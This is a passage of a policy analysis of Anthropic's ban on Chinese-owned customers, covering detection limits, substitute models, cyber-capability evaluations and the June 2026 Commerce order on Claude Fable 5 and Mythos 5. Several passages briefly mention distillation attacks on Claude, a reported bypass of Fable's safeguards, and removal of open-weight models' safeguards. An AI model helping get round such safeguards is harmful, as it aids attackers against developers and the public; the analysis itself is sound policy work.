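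Server addresses and payment patterns are easy to share but go out of date quickly, whereas information about who owns a company lasts longer. If Anthropic worked out that a Singapore firm belonged to Ant, a cloud provider could use that information for years. OpenAI would have less use for it because it is willing to sell to such firms. Developers can cooperate far more easily to stop distillation, which they all forbid, than to block Chinese-owned firms, on which their rules differ.

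When developers share flags, they also spread mistakes. If one developer wrongly flags a legitimate customer, that customer might lose access to every major American model in the same week, with no single company to appeal to.

### Why the cases caught don't give a rate

The distillers came to light because they sent enormous numbers of similar requests, and Ant and ByteDance because a few of their thousands of employees talked to a newspaper. A Chinese-owned design studio of thirty people that uses Claude to answer emails is unlikely to be exposed in either way, so it could go unnoticed for years. Anthropic's disclosures therefore probably overrepresent AI labs and underrepresent ordinary firms, which make up most of the firms the ownership rule covers.

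A developer can't tell from the number of barred customers' accounts it has closed how many it has missed. Suppose it has closed 24,000. If it caught 80 percent of such accounts, there were 30,000 and it missed 6,000. If it caught 10 percent, there were 240,000 and it missed 216,000.

Rising totals are just as ambiguous. In June Anthropic called the 28.8 million exchanges the largest known attack of its kind on the company. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was attributing 151 million exchanges to an Alibaba campaign and naming seven Chinese labs. If the two figures describe the same campaign, the June count missed about four fifths of it. If they describe different campaigns, a much larger one was still unknown or undisclosed when Anthropic wrote to the senators.

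Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic can measure a drop only in traffic it recognises as distillation, so some of the drop could come from distillers who have learned to make their traffic look like other customers'. Distillation is also hard to recognise when labs buy transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers, as ClawBeat reports some have done, because those labs don't send the requests to Claude themselves.

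A second, independent search would help estimate what share of barred companies a developer catches. If a newspaper found 20 barred companies using Claude and Anthropic had already caught 4 of them, Anthropic would seem to be catching about one in five. This estimate assumes that the newspaper's companies are typical, which they probably wouldn't be, because journalists hear about large firms first. Anthropic has not said whether it knew about Ant's accounts before the Financial Times did. If it didn't, that would be a bad sign for its detection, since Ant is one of the best-known companies in China.

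A developer could get a better estimate by picking a few hundred business customers at random and tracing each one's owners as far as the records go. The share found to be barred, say 2 percent, would be a reasonable estimate for customers who hold their own accounts. It would not cover firms that reach the models through a relay, unless the relay opened its records too.

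## What a ban achieves when other models are available

Catching a barred firm achieves little if the firm can do just as well without the model. Heron Freight could give its customs forms to another model the same afternoon. The argument for denying a firm access depends on four premises:

1. The firm needs the model for work that the developer or its government has reason to hinder.
2. The firm can't get the model by another route.
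3. No substitute open to the firm is nearly as good.
4. Working without the model sets the firm back.

Slowing the firm down serves no purpose if its work is harmless, and the ban doesn't slow it at all if any of the other premises is false. Usually each premise is partly true, so asking how much a ban sets a firm back is more useful than asking whether it works.

Some barred firms do work that Washington wants to hinder. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department had designated some of the firms Anthropic cut off as Chinese military companies. A civilian business may also have military customers. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that a wide array of companies help China's army adopt new technology, from underwater drones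 to software for combat decisions. But the design studio in Milan wants Claude for ordinary office work, and slowing that work does nothing for American security.

As Ant and ByteDance showed, some firms can also get the model by evading the ban, but evasion suits some uses better than others. An engineer with a private subscription loses a day's work if Anthropic closes the account, but a company that has built a product on Claude for thousands of customers could lose the product. The company therefore has much more reason to choose a model it won't lose access to.

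### A simple measure of the loss

Suppose a firm's use of the barred model is worth F to it, and the best substitute would be worth S. After the ban, a share e of the firm's use continues by evasion and is still worth F, while the rest moves to the substitute. The firm now gets eF + (1 − e)S instead of F. Subtracting this from F gives its loss:

(1 − e) × (F − S)

With invented values of e = 0.3, F = 100 and S = 85, the loss is 0.7 × 15 = 10.5. If the ban took away everything the model does for the firm, the loss would be 100.

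If a rival frontier developer keeps selling to the firm, and its model is worth 98, the loss falls to 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. This is close to the real situation, because OpenAI and Google sell to Singapore subsidiaries of large Chinese groups.

| Invented case | e | F | S | Loss to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best substitute is an open-weight model | 0.3 | 100 | 85 | 10.5 |
| Same, with no evasion | 0 | 100 | 85 | 15 |
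| Rival frontier developer keeps selling | 0.3 | 100 | 98 | 1.4 |
| Same, with no evasion | 0 | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| Hard task that open-weight models do badly | 0.3 | 100 | 50 | 35 |

If the first developer stopped all evasion while the rival kept selling, the loss would rise only from 1.4 to 2. If it instead persuaded the rival to join the ban, the loss would rise to 10.5 without additional identity checks.

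The formula is crude because it leaves out the fees evaders pay middlemen, their risk of losing their accounts, and the one-off cost of moving software from one model to another. If S is higher than F, the loss is zero, since the firm would have switched already. The formula also holds S fixed, although a ban might raise it by sending customers and money to the substitute's maker.

### How close the substitutes are

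The best open-weight models come from China, and late in 2026 they were about three months behind the best American models on one broad measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on the same scale. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

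The lag depends a good deal on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November, and it had grown daily since because no better open-weight model had come out. Raschka counts only publicly available models. American labs may have reached these scores earlier in private, but that matters less here because customers can't buy private models.

Other estimates put the lag higher. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that model, released in June by Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), with an OpenAI model from December 2025, a lag of about six months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a four-month estimate from Mozilla. The three figures fall over the year,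 but they come from different tests, so they aren't good evidence of a trend.

The gap is also narrowing in percentage terms. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed US models by 10 to 15 percent on average over twelve months, then by 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent in October. It is hard to know what these percentages mean for a customer. Kimi's 337 points are 8 percent below Claude's 368, but that does not show whether Kimi is 8 percent less useful.

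If the three-month lag holds, a barred firm will always be about three months behind, because the American models will keep improving. A hotel chain would hardly notice the gap, but an AI lab that uses the model to write its own research code might.

#### The gap on different tasks

An average hides very large differences between tasks. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against two American models that were on sale at the time, and its scores, in percent, were:

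| Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91 | 91 | 96 |
| Advanced high-school mathematics | 98 | 96 | 99 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 75 | 87 | 81 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 42 | 61 | 78 |
| Building attacks on browser software | 21 | 38 | 41 |

A firm that switched to GLM-5.2 would have lost almost nothing on science questions but a lot on long programming jobs. CAISI wrote the program-rewriting test and has not published it, so no developer could have trained its model on the answers. On this test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed its coding ability between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

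Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June, based on users' experience. It judged Chinese models close to American ones for short tasks and conversation in Chinese, but too unstable for jobs that run for hours and use many tools. It expected them to need another one to two years to catch up in complex programming.

That forecast may already be too pessimistic about Chinese models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts the results that Moonshot published for Kimi K3 in July. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests but the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot chose the tests, so the counts probably overstate how good K3 is. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, improved most at repeated coding, tool use and debugging, and overtook OpenAI's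 GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis index. By December, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models on that index by 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). That narrow range suggests that the top closed models were within about a point of one another, so a firm that loses access to one of them loses little if it can still buy another.

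Lower prices narrow the gap further. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as a possible match for the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. A firm with a fixed budget might get more done with a slightly worse model that it can afford to run all day.

### What Chinese firms used instead

It is hard to say what Chinese firms adopted in place of Claude, partly because many of them kept access to it. Chang (2026), in *Beyond Claude Code*, reports that Anthropic's models remained popular in China and that developers there routinely found workarounds. ByteDance makes its own coding tool, Trae, yet it paid for engineers' Claude subscriptions. Those engineers evidently thought Claude was better for at least some of their work, which is good evidence that F was still above S in the first half of 2026.

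The clearest switch to another tool came that July. *Alibaba Prohibits Employees from Using Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) reports that Alibaba banned Claude Code from 10 July and directed staff to its own tool, Qoder. The same week, a vulnerability database overseen by China's industry ministry urged organisations to uninstall or upgrade some versions of Claude Code. Chang reports that analysts expected the warning to push more developers towards Trae and Qoder.

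Anthropic's ban caused this switch only indirectly. Alibaba and the Chinese government were reacting to the tracking code that Anthropic had hidden in the tool partly to enforce its restrictions. Beijing also wants Chinese companies to rely on Chinese technology, so some would have switched anyway. None of these reports measures how many switched.

Critics argue that denying access to American models promotes Chinese ones. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, predicts that most foreigners who lose the best American models will switch to "good enough" Chinese ones. Lo was responding mainly to the US government's order of June 2026, but also describes how Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase had cut off their Hong Kong staff from Claude because of Anthropic's terms. Both banks are American, so Anthropic had lost customers who posed no ownership problem because of a rule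 about location. Fortune (2026) likewise suggests that foreign customers may switch to homegrown models, though it adds that Europe has no real rival to the American ones.

Z.ai's revenue offers a rough test of the critics' argument. The company, then called Zhipu, advertised for OpenAI's Chinese customers in 2024, so it should have been among the main beneficiaries. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue reached $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022. That growth began before OpenAI's block of July 2024 and Anthropic's ban of September 2025, and it should have sped up if either had sent Z.ai a large number of paying customers. A smaller effect could easily be missed in such rough figures, and revenue doesn't reflect people who run Z.ai's open-weight models for free.

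### Whether denial slows Chinese industry

The case for denying access is strongest for long programming tasks, where American models were clearly ahead in mid-2026. AI labs and weapons designers both need a lot of software, and even a modest handicap could compound if it slows the work that produces the next Chinese model. The lead might also matter more to a military than to a business, since the consequences of losing to a rival are worse in war than in commerce.

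The critics have a better case for ordinary office work, where Chinese models are already nearly as good as American ones. A ban on that use does little harm to Chinese firms and may bring Chinese developers income, feedback and experienced users. Zhou notes that Anthropic's prospectus also mentions that China might restrict demand for American models in return, which would strengthen this effect.

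Supporters and critics probably both exaggerate what Anthropic's ban does on its own. If a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is barred and switches to GPT or Gemini, it isn't slowed much, and Moonshot and Z.ai don't gain a customer. The ban can seriously harm Chinese industry or greatly help Chinese suppliers only to the extent that other frontier developers also refuse to sell to these customers.

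The shrinking gap doesn't settle the dispute. Chinese models narrowed it after September 2025, as one would expect if the ban failed, but they might have narrowed it faster with unrestricted access to Claude. They might also have distilled American models despite the ban. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the ban, and one company's restriction has little influence compared with chip supplies, investment and research talent.

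### What the ban costs Anthropic

In September 2025, an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would affect revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor. The latest public figure seems to be from February 2026, when Amodei wrote that Anthropic had chosen to forgo "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

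The two figures are roughly compatible, but neither comes with a calculation or a period, so they could cover one year's sales or several. Amodei also had a reason to stress the lost revenue. He cited it as evidence of Anthropic's loyalty while the Department of War was threatening to label the company a supply chain risk for refusing to drop two limits on military use.

Anthropic could afford the loss. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2025) reports in *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* that the company announced $13 billion of new funding in the week of the ban. A loss of $200 million would have equalled about 1.5 percent of that. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked at international firms in China, told AFP that the immediate commercial effect "may be modest", partly because many Chinese groups had already chosen local models. The same sum would be very large for a Chinese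 supplier. Even the low end of the executive's range is about as much as Z.ai earned in all of 2025, although firms that switched to cheaper models would have spent less on them than on Claude.

When a barred firm evades the ban, both the firm and Anthropic lose less from it. If 30 percent of the barred use continues through private subscriptions and resellers that buy at the normal price, Anthropic keeps roughly 30 percent of the revenue. Better enforcement therefore costs Anthropic the sales it ends as well as the expense of investigators. With stolen accounts, however, Anthropic may have to supply the service without being able to collect payment.

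### The effect on a single hacking group

For a national industry, the loss that matters is the average over thousands of firms and several years. A hacking group, however, may need the best model for only a week, and it is much more willing than a bank to use stolen accounts. If it regains access quickly enough to keep 80 percent of its use, even a 50-point gap between the models means an average loss of only 0.2 × 50 = 10 points.

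In July 2026, Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models in hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never turned one into an attack that could run any code the attacker wanted, whereas the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would probably have been harder to attack.

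These results overstate what a hacker loses when a developer closes an account. The testers used American models with some safeguards switched off, but paying customers get the models with those safeguards on, and the developer's investigators may notice an attack. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the tested tasks, and CAISI points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. A weaker model that never refuses may already be more useful for some attacks.

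Moonshot seems to have recognised the danger. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If Moonshot did this by weakening the skill itself, a hacker would have to train the skill back in, which is harder than removing the model's refusals. Older open-weight models without that limit are still available.

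The developer also cannot monitor a hacker who switches to an open-weight model. Anthropic found the 2025 campaign because the attackers used Claude, and it could then warn some of the targets. If the attackers had used an open-weight model, the campaign might have gone unnoticed until after data was stolen.

The chance to observe misuse is a poor reason to leave a hacking group's accounts open for months, because the developer would be helping with every attack it watched. It is an even weaker reason to oppose the ownership rule, because most of the firms that rule excludes were never going to hack anyone, and Anthropic learns little about misuse from their routine paperwork.

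## How company bans compare with government lists

Anthropic's ownership rule excludes Heron Freight and the design studio in Milan, though neither is on a government list. Conversely, American developers may be free to sell model access to a Chinese company that the US government has listed as a security threat, because the best-known American list restricts exports, and answering a prompt may not count as an export.

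### The Entity List and Treasury sanctions

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Entity List under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Officials from several departments vote on whom to add. They need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a party is acting or may act against American security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send a listed party controlled goods, software or technology needs a licence, and Commerce often presumes it will refuse. Foreign sellers may need one too, because the export rules cover some foreign-made products that contain American technology.

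Treasury sanctions are much harsher. When the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control blocks a company, Americans must freeze any of its property that they hold and stop doing business with it, which normally includes providing services as well as goods. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud-based services. A blocked company might argue that a chatbot's answers are "informational materials", which the main sanctions statute exempts, but a developer that relied on this argument would be taking a large risk.

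In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek to its Entity List over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. It added Zhipu, now Z.ai, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence two months later. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba do not seem to have been on the list at the end of 2025, and it is uncertain whether Commerce has added any of them since.

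Other American lists have much weaker effects. Since 2021, SenseTime has been on a Treasury list that stops Americans from buying its shares but not from selling it services. In January 2025, the Defense Department put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies, which mainly limits Pentagon contracts. A report that a Chinese company is "blacklisted" therefore doesn't establish whether an American developer may serve it.

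### Whether remote use of a model is an export

The Commerce Department has traditionally treated remote use of software as a service, not an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, a company could let foreigners use software on an American server as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three advisory opinions on remote access, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have widely relied on.

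If an engineer at Z.ai sends a question through an API to a model in Virginia, the parameters stay in Virginia and only text goes to Beijing. On the traditional view, the Entity List alone would not stop an American developer from selling Z.ai that access. Other rules restrict help for weapons programmes and military intelligence, and an answer might itself contain controlled technology, such as instructions for making a restricted part. A cautious developer would probably refuse Z.ai anyway, but the listing doesn't clearly require it to.

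The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, a pending bill, would give Commerce clearer authority to require a licence when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network, if the Secretary finds that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The bill would not ban anything by itself. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* also lists it. There is no sign that it has become law.

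The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access covers chips rather than models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at just under 16,000.

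The chip rule's ownership test resembles Anthropic's. A customer in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, and data centres must check direct and indirect ownership or control. A data centre that already has its chips may also need a licence if it starts supplying more than the threshold to such companies. Data centres that were doing so before the rule came out must get a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions. So if a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia rents a thousand H100s, the data centre or its supplier may need a licence. But the rule doesn't clearly restrict the same company from paying OpenAI for answers computed on similar chips.

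The November rule also removed the export category for model parameters, created by a January 2025 rule that was never enforced. Even if the Remote Access Security Act passes, Commerce would probably have to define which models to control before it could license their use.

### How the official 50 percent rules differ from Anthropic's

Treasury's 50 percent rule blocks any company in which blocked parties together own at least half. Commerce had no equivalent until September 2025, so suppliers could deal with an unlisted subsidiary of a company on the Entity List unless the subsidiary was acting as a front.

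The Commerce Department closed this loophole for about six weeks with the Affiliates Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) says the rule extended Entity List restrictions to any entity at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties. The Bureau suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 under a trade deal with China. Squire Patton Boggs (2025) report that, in exchange, China suspended its October controls on rare earths and agreed to license exports of several minerals that American manufacturers need.

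The Affiliates Rule is suspended until 10 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) set that date a few days before the one-year suspension was due to end. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal. A listed company's subsidiaries are therefore not automatically restricted, for reasons that have little to do with whether they are dangerous.

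The table shows how the rules apply to some of the ownership structures discussed earlier, assuming that Treasury or Commerce has listed every Chinese owner and that the Affiliates Rule is in force.

| Firm | Treasury's rule | Affiliates Rule | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint venture, half Chinese-owned | Covered | Covered | Depends on control |
| Chain of two 60 percent stakes | Covered | Covered | Excluded |
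| Two unrelated 30 percent investors | Covered | Covered | Probably excluded |
| Heron, with a 45 percent parent that picks the board | Not covered | Not covered, but a warning sign | Excluded |
| American subsidiary, wholly Chinese-owned | Covered | Not covered | Excluded |

The joint venture falls under both official rules because the Chinese partner owns half of it, and both rules apply at 50% ownership or more. If the German partner bought a single share from the Chinese partner, neither official rule would apply. The purchase would make no difference under Anthropic's rule if the Chinese partner could still appoint the chief executive.

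Both departments calculate ownership separately at each step in a chain of companies. Kharon gives an example in which two listed companies own 35 and 15 percent of company C, and C owns half of company D. C is restricted because the two stakes add up to 50 percent, and D is restricted because C owns half of it. Multiplying the stakes instead would give the listed companies only 25 percent of D. Calculating step by step also restricts the company at the end of a chain of two 60 percent stakes.

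If two listed investors each own 30 percent of a firm, their stakes count together as 60 percent and the firm is covered, even if the investors have never met or are on different lists. If only one is listed, the firm isn't covered. Under the Affiliates Rule, a significant minority stake would still be a red flag that calls for further checks. An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a firm but can't establish how much would have to get a licence before going ahead.

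The answers for the two government rules all assume that the owners are listed. If they aren't, neither rule covers any firm in the table, but the answers for Anthropic's ban stay the same. This is by far the largest practical difference, since most Chinese companies are not on any American list.

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Commerce can also restrict a product by writing to the company that sells it, without listing any buyer. It did this to Anthropic in June 2026, shortly after the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that both were the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public with safeguards, while Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, was available to a smaller group of customers.

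According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. The officials worried that users could then use the model's full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report. Anthropic said it could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

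Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the reasons for the order. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without any bypass. It also argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

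#### The legal basis

The order was an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. According to Just Security, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export law to the mere use of a model.

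Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a regulation on exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is a poor fit for a worldwide order, which also covers people with no obvious connection to those services, such as a dentist in Toronto. The other, broader ground was a part of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Commerce still had to show that using Fable amounted to exporting it.

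For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the idea of a "deemed export". If an American company releases controlled technology to a Brazilian engineer in Texas, the law can treat this as an export to Brazil. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a chat with Fable probably doesn't release controlled technology, because the user never sees the parameters, the design or the source code.

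Commerce's best reply is probably that customers might distill the model from its answers. But according to the essay, engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and the deemed-export rule still exempts finished programs. It is therefore hard to argue that the mere possibility of distillation makes every answer a release of the model.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a restricted item. This theory would fit answers about missile guidance much better than answers about everyday topics such as travel. Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers, so it did not rely on this theory.

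#### The return of access

The order quickly drew objections. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would persuade him to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

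On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. This did not help ordinary users of Fable 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. He cited the Bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic also proposed an industry-wide way to score how serious a bypass is.

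No court seems to have ruled on the order before it ended, so it is still uncertain whether Commerce can treat access to a model as an export. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Companies can't safely assume that the old advisory opinions would protect them from a similar letter.

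### Voluntary and compelled refusals

A developer's refusal to sell is voluntary only if the sale would have been lawful. Anthropic could lawfully have kept selling to many of the Chinese-owned firms it dropped in September 2025, as OpenAI and Google still do. In June 2026, however, it would have needed a licence to give Fable 5 to foreigners, unless a court had found the order invalid.

Anthropic's rules and the government's order excluded different users. A British nurse in London could use Fable under Anthropic's rules, but the order cut her off. Anthropic's ownership rule excluded a Chinese company's subsidiary incorporated in Delaware. The order alone would not have stopped that subsidiary from using Fable, because the export regulations don't define a company incorporated in the United States as foreign. Its foreign employees, however, would have needed a licence.

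American customers are harder to classify. The order did not require Anthropic to cut them off, and a developer that already knew every user's nationality could have kept serving them. Anthropic didn't know its users' nationalities, so its only sure way to obey was to turn the models off for everyone. It seems fairest to call this a compelled refusal, since Anthropic would not otherwise have cut these customers off and was trying to get the cutoff reversed.

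Government requests fall between company bans and government lists. On the day Lutnick eased the Mythos restrictions, another AI developer announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models first to a small group of partners. Mayer Brown mentions no licence requirement in that case, so the developer was presumably free to decline. But Commerce had just taken a competitor's best models off the market, and the developer may reasonably have feared the same, which would make its agreement voluntary only in a weak sense.

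### Evidence, speed and appeals

The table compares a developer's ban with the two main kinds of government listing.

| | Developer's ban | Entity List | Treasury blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Location, ownership or conduct | Activity against US security or foreign policy | Criteria of a sanctions programme |
| Evidence | Reasonable belief | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | Official file, which may be partly classified |
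| Speed | Can be immediate | Needs a vote by several departments | Immediate once announced, after an investigation |
| Publicity | Usually private | Published | Published |
| Penalty for evasion | Lost access, possibly a lawsuit | Fines or prison | Fines or prison |
| Third parties affected | That developer's resellers and customers | Anyone handling controlled American items | All Americans, and often foreign banks |
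| Appeal | To the developer, then arbitration for businesses | To the officials who keep the list | To Treasury, then the courts |
| Removal | Developer decides | Officials must agree unanimously | Treasury decides |

The most important difference between company bans and government lists is probably the penalty. A middleman who resells Claude to a barred company risks losing his account and perhaps being sued for breach of contract. If he knowingly sends a controlled chip to a company on the US Entity List, he can face up to 20 years in prison. Export law doesn't stop all smuggling, but it gives people a much stronger reason to refuse these deals than Anthropic's terms do.

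A public listing also affects suppliers that the government has never contacted. When Commerce lists a company, banks, shippers and chip makers worldwide can see its name and often stop dealing with it. But Google may never find out that Anthropic has closed a customer's account. This limits the effect of Anthropic's ban and also the damage if Anthropic has made a mistake, because the customer can buy another model without having to explain itself.

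Getting off a government list can be difficult. Officials can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but can remove it only by unanimous vote. The Bureau estimates that a removal request takes 15 hours to prepare, presumably not counting the time needed to change whatever led to the listing. Large companies can sometimes resolve a problem faster. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reports that Arrow Electronics, an American distributor, got clearance to resume normal business ten days after it took action.

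In principle, a company can escape an ownership ban more easily than a government listing. If Heron's founders bought out the Shenzhen parent, Anthropic would no longer have a reason to exclude Heron, whatever the company had done before. But Anthropic has no legal duty to take a customer back, and a court is unlikely to order it to. A company that Treasury has blocked can at least ask a judge to review whether the department followed the law.

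Governments, like developers, can act quickly and in secret, as the June order showed. Lutnick restricted two models by private letter, without a review by other agencies, and Anthropic complied the same day. The government moved faster by skipping much of the openness and review that normally make a listing easier to trust than a company's decision.

### Gaps in the law

Anthropic's ownership rule clearly covers customers that the law does not restrict. These include foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies that are not on government lists and, while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, most subsidiaries of those that are. On the traditional view of remote access, they also include the listed companies themselves.

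The government knowingly left some of these gaps. Commerce wrote a rule to cover the subsidiaries, then suspended it as part of a deal on rare earths. Anthropic still refuses to serve firms that Washington has agreed, for now, not to restrict automatically. People who think the deal was a mistake will see this as a useful backstop, while those who think elected governments should manage relations with China may see a private company second-guessing them.

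The decision not to control remote access to models is less clear-cut. The House voted overwhelmingly for new powers, but the Senate has not acted, so it is more reasonable here to describe Anthropic as filling a gap while Congress decides. Its ban fills only part of that gap, because other frontier developers sell to many of the same companies and evading the ban carries little legal risk.

### Developers' evidence and government listings

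Closing an account for conduct can produce evidence that a government could use. If a developer can trace requests to named researchers at a Chinese lab, officials may have the specific facts that the Entity List requires. The threat reports described earlier contain similar leads about hackers and propagandists. An ownership ban produces much less evidence. It may show that a firm in Singapore belongs to a company in Shenzhen, but not that either has done anything wrong.

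There is no clear public case of a developer's ban leading to a government listing. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu eight months before Anthropic introduced its ownership rule. The American security agencies' September 2026 advisory named six Chinese companies in connection with distillation, including four that Anthropic had accused, so developers' evidence may well have contributed to it. But the advisory is only a warning and does not make it illegal to serve the companies it names.

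Private information can prompt Commerce to act quickly. If the press reports about June are right, an American company's complaint led to the order within days or weeks of Fable's release. But the complaint was about Anthropic, which thought the evidence was poor. Officials therefore have reason to test what companies tell them before acting on it, especially when the informant might be a competitor.

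### Whether company bans let governments avoid deciding

There is little evidence that any government has postponed a difficult law because it believed companies were already handling the problem, though this is plausible. The trade talks are enough to explain the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Officials also could not sensibly rely on an ownership rule that only one major developer, Anthropic, seems to have, and Anthropic itself campaigns for stricter export controls.

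The American government was not always consistent in its decisions about AI in 2026. It restricted Fable, then withdrew the restriction after 18 days. Five months later it tightened the rules on remote use of chips and removed the old category for model parameters.

Another developer's limited release in June, made at the government's request, is better evidence for the claim. Officials got a restriction without having to issue an order or defend one in court. If such requests become common, whether access to a model is an export could stay unsettled for years, because nobody would have a formal order to challenge.

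### Chinese countermeasures

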